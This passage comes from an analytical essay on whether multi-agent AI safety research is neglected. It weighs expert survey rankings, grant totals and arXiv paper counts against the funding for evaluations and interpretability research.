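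- *Importance:* solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage.
- *Tractability:* another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

An area's "promise" is its average importance score multiplied by its average tractability score, with a maximum of 25. For example, "multi-agent metrics and evaluations" averaged 4.43 for importance and 4.14 for tractability, so its promise was 18.35 (calculated from the unrounded averages). The researchers left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

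| Survey category | Areas ranked | Ranks | Average promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations (two categories combined) | 8 | 2nd to 25th | 17.8 |
| Multi-agent interactions | 6 | 7th to 18th | 17.5 |
| Interpretability, explainability and transparency | 7 | 13th to 60th | 13.5 |
| Cooperative AI and mechanism design | 3 | 56th to 64th | 10.8 |

The experts rated multi-agent research well above interpretability and about as highly as evaluations, which have received many times more money. All six multi-agent areas were in the top 18. They covered metrics, security, emergent behaviour, communication, collusion, and the stability of networks of agents.

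The survey results don't similarly support the rest of the wide count. Cooperative AI scored almost as high as multi-agent research on tractability (3.5 to 3.75 against 3.8 to 4.25) but much lower on importance (2.8 to 3.2 against 4.0 to 4.57). The respondents thought more money would bring progress in cooperative AI but doubted it would prevent severe harm. Cooperative AI might have ranked higher if the survey had asked about benefits as well as disasters.

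Only four to seven respondents scored each multi-agent area. If one of the seven who rated the importance of multi-agent metrics had given a score one point lower, that area would have fallen from 7th to 10th.

The respondents also chose what to rate, so people who work on multi-agent problems may have been scoring their own field. Multi-agent security had the second-lowest spread of scores among the areas the researchers analysed for consensus, but seven specialists agreeing that their own field matters is not strong evidence. A better reason to take the ranking seriously is that specialists did not always score their own field highly. Those who rated cooperative AI gave it low scores, and those who rated interpretability put most of its areas in the middle of the list.

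O'Brien and colleagues recommended that funders pay for multi-agent testbeds within two years, and the joint call of June 2026 makes testbeds a priority. The call offers up to $10 million in total for four broad subjects. The survey's figure was $10 million for each area, which would come to $60 million for all six multi-agent areas.

Agent security has a separate ranking, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the AI security company Irregular. One of its themes is the governance of AI agents under attack. Irregular found that the most cost-effective priorities were shared resources, assessment methods, and incident response plans. Many of the most important priorities need governments or large institutions, which could justify a budget as large as ARIA's for this part of the wide count.

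### What publication counts can add

Paper counts are a useful check on grant totals because they also include work that universities and companies pay for themselves. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts papers on the preprint server arXiv by searching titles and abstracts. The number of interpretability papers rose nearly tenfold, from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. A separate search for AI safety papers of all kinds, counting each paper once, found 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. Interpretability has therefore grown at about the same pace as the whole field.

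The multi-agent search in the same essay is much less useful for this purpose because it includes arXiv's robotics category. It could match a paper on how a team of warehouse robots avoids collisions, even if the paper doesn't address any conflict between principals. The interpretability search had a similar problem, and its count fell severalfold after the author dropped the bare word "interpretability", which had matched many ordinary machine learning papers. Comparing a cleaned interpretability count with an uncleaned multi-agent one would make multi-agent safety look far better studied than it is.

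A fair count would require applying the agents, principals and purpose tests to a random sample of the abstracts, as with a long list of grants. Until someone does this, publication counts are not evidence for or against the claim of neglect.

### Does a small share mean neglect?

The best argument that multi-agent research is neglected is that surveyed experts gave it almost the same average score as evaluations, yet evaluations have received at least 19 times as much documented grant money under the narrow count. If extra money does the most good where promise is high and funding is low, multi-agent research should be among the first areas to get more.

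There are other possible explanations for the small share, and some of them can be tested against the figures.

A shortage of strong proposals probably held back the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2024, when it funded under 1 per cent of its applicants and still had money left. The AI Safety Fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, and two of the 11 were on multi-agent systems, although none of its calls was mainly about them. Two projects are not many, but they show that good multi-agent proposals could win funding in competition with other safety research. A shortage at one funder in one year cannot explain why funders with much larger budgets had no dedicated call before 2026.

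Multi-agent research may cost less than evaluations, so less money could support as much of it. A researcher can simulate a market or a fishery with a few language models, while METR employs a large technical staff to test the most advanced agents. Judging by grant sizes, the difference seems modest. The foundation's three research grants in 2024 averaged $285,000, and Schmidt Sciences' 27 evaluation projects averaged about $370,000, or 1.3 times as much. Adjusting for that would reduce the gap under the narrow count from 19–30 times to about 15–23 times. Costs will also rise as researchers move from toy simulations to realistic ones, as ARIA's £10 million for building and running the Arena shows.

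*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls the threats it covers understudied, but also describes the research as scattered across at least seven fields, including game theory, cybersecurity and distributed systems. Some grants in those fields must pay for relevant work under other names, but it is unclear whether they could pay for enough of it to change the comparison with interpretability and evaluations.

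The narrow count would have to rise by $69 million to match the lower total for evaluations. That is 46 per cent of everything Coefficient Giving's technical safety team granted in 2025, and the count is unlikely to have missed so much multi-agent research. To match interpretability's documented grants, the count would have to rise by only $3.4 million to $6.2 million, or 2 to 4 per cent of the same sum. Uncounted funding could therefore close the gap with interpretability, but probably not the gap with evaluations.

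Apollo Research says it became a company partly because demand for its evaluations was growing fast, and OpenAI's interest in Goodfire suggests that there is also a market for interpretability. Both fields can therefore receive money that grant totals don't include, which would make the real gap wider than the ratios above. But companies may also be paying for multi-agent research internally, so the ratios could either understate or overstate the gap.

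Another objection is that evaluations may also be underfunded. O'Brien and colleagues concluded this about tests for dangerous capabilities. Of the 31 respondents who favoured this work, five volunteered that a lack of money for talented staff was the main obstacle. Multi-agent safety's smaller share shows that funders give it lower priority than evaluations, but not how much money either field needs. The survey's figure of $10 million per area is the closest thing to an estimate of need, and the documented awards for all of multi-agent safety since 2021 total well below that.

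The small share could also reflect timing. *A genealogy of AI safety* found no itemised money for evaluations before 2024 and $96.7 million since then, nearly all of it in two years. Multi-agent research may be starting a similar rise, as the joint call and Scaling Trust both date from 2026. If funders award everything they have promised, the wide count will reach between $79.5 million and $92.5 million, about the same as the evaluation grants made so far. The narrow count would reach $13.8 million, and evaluations have already received five to eight times that amount.
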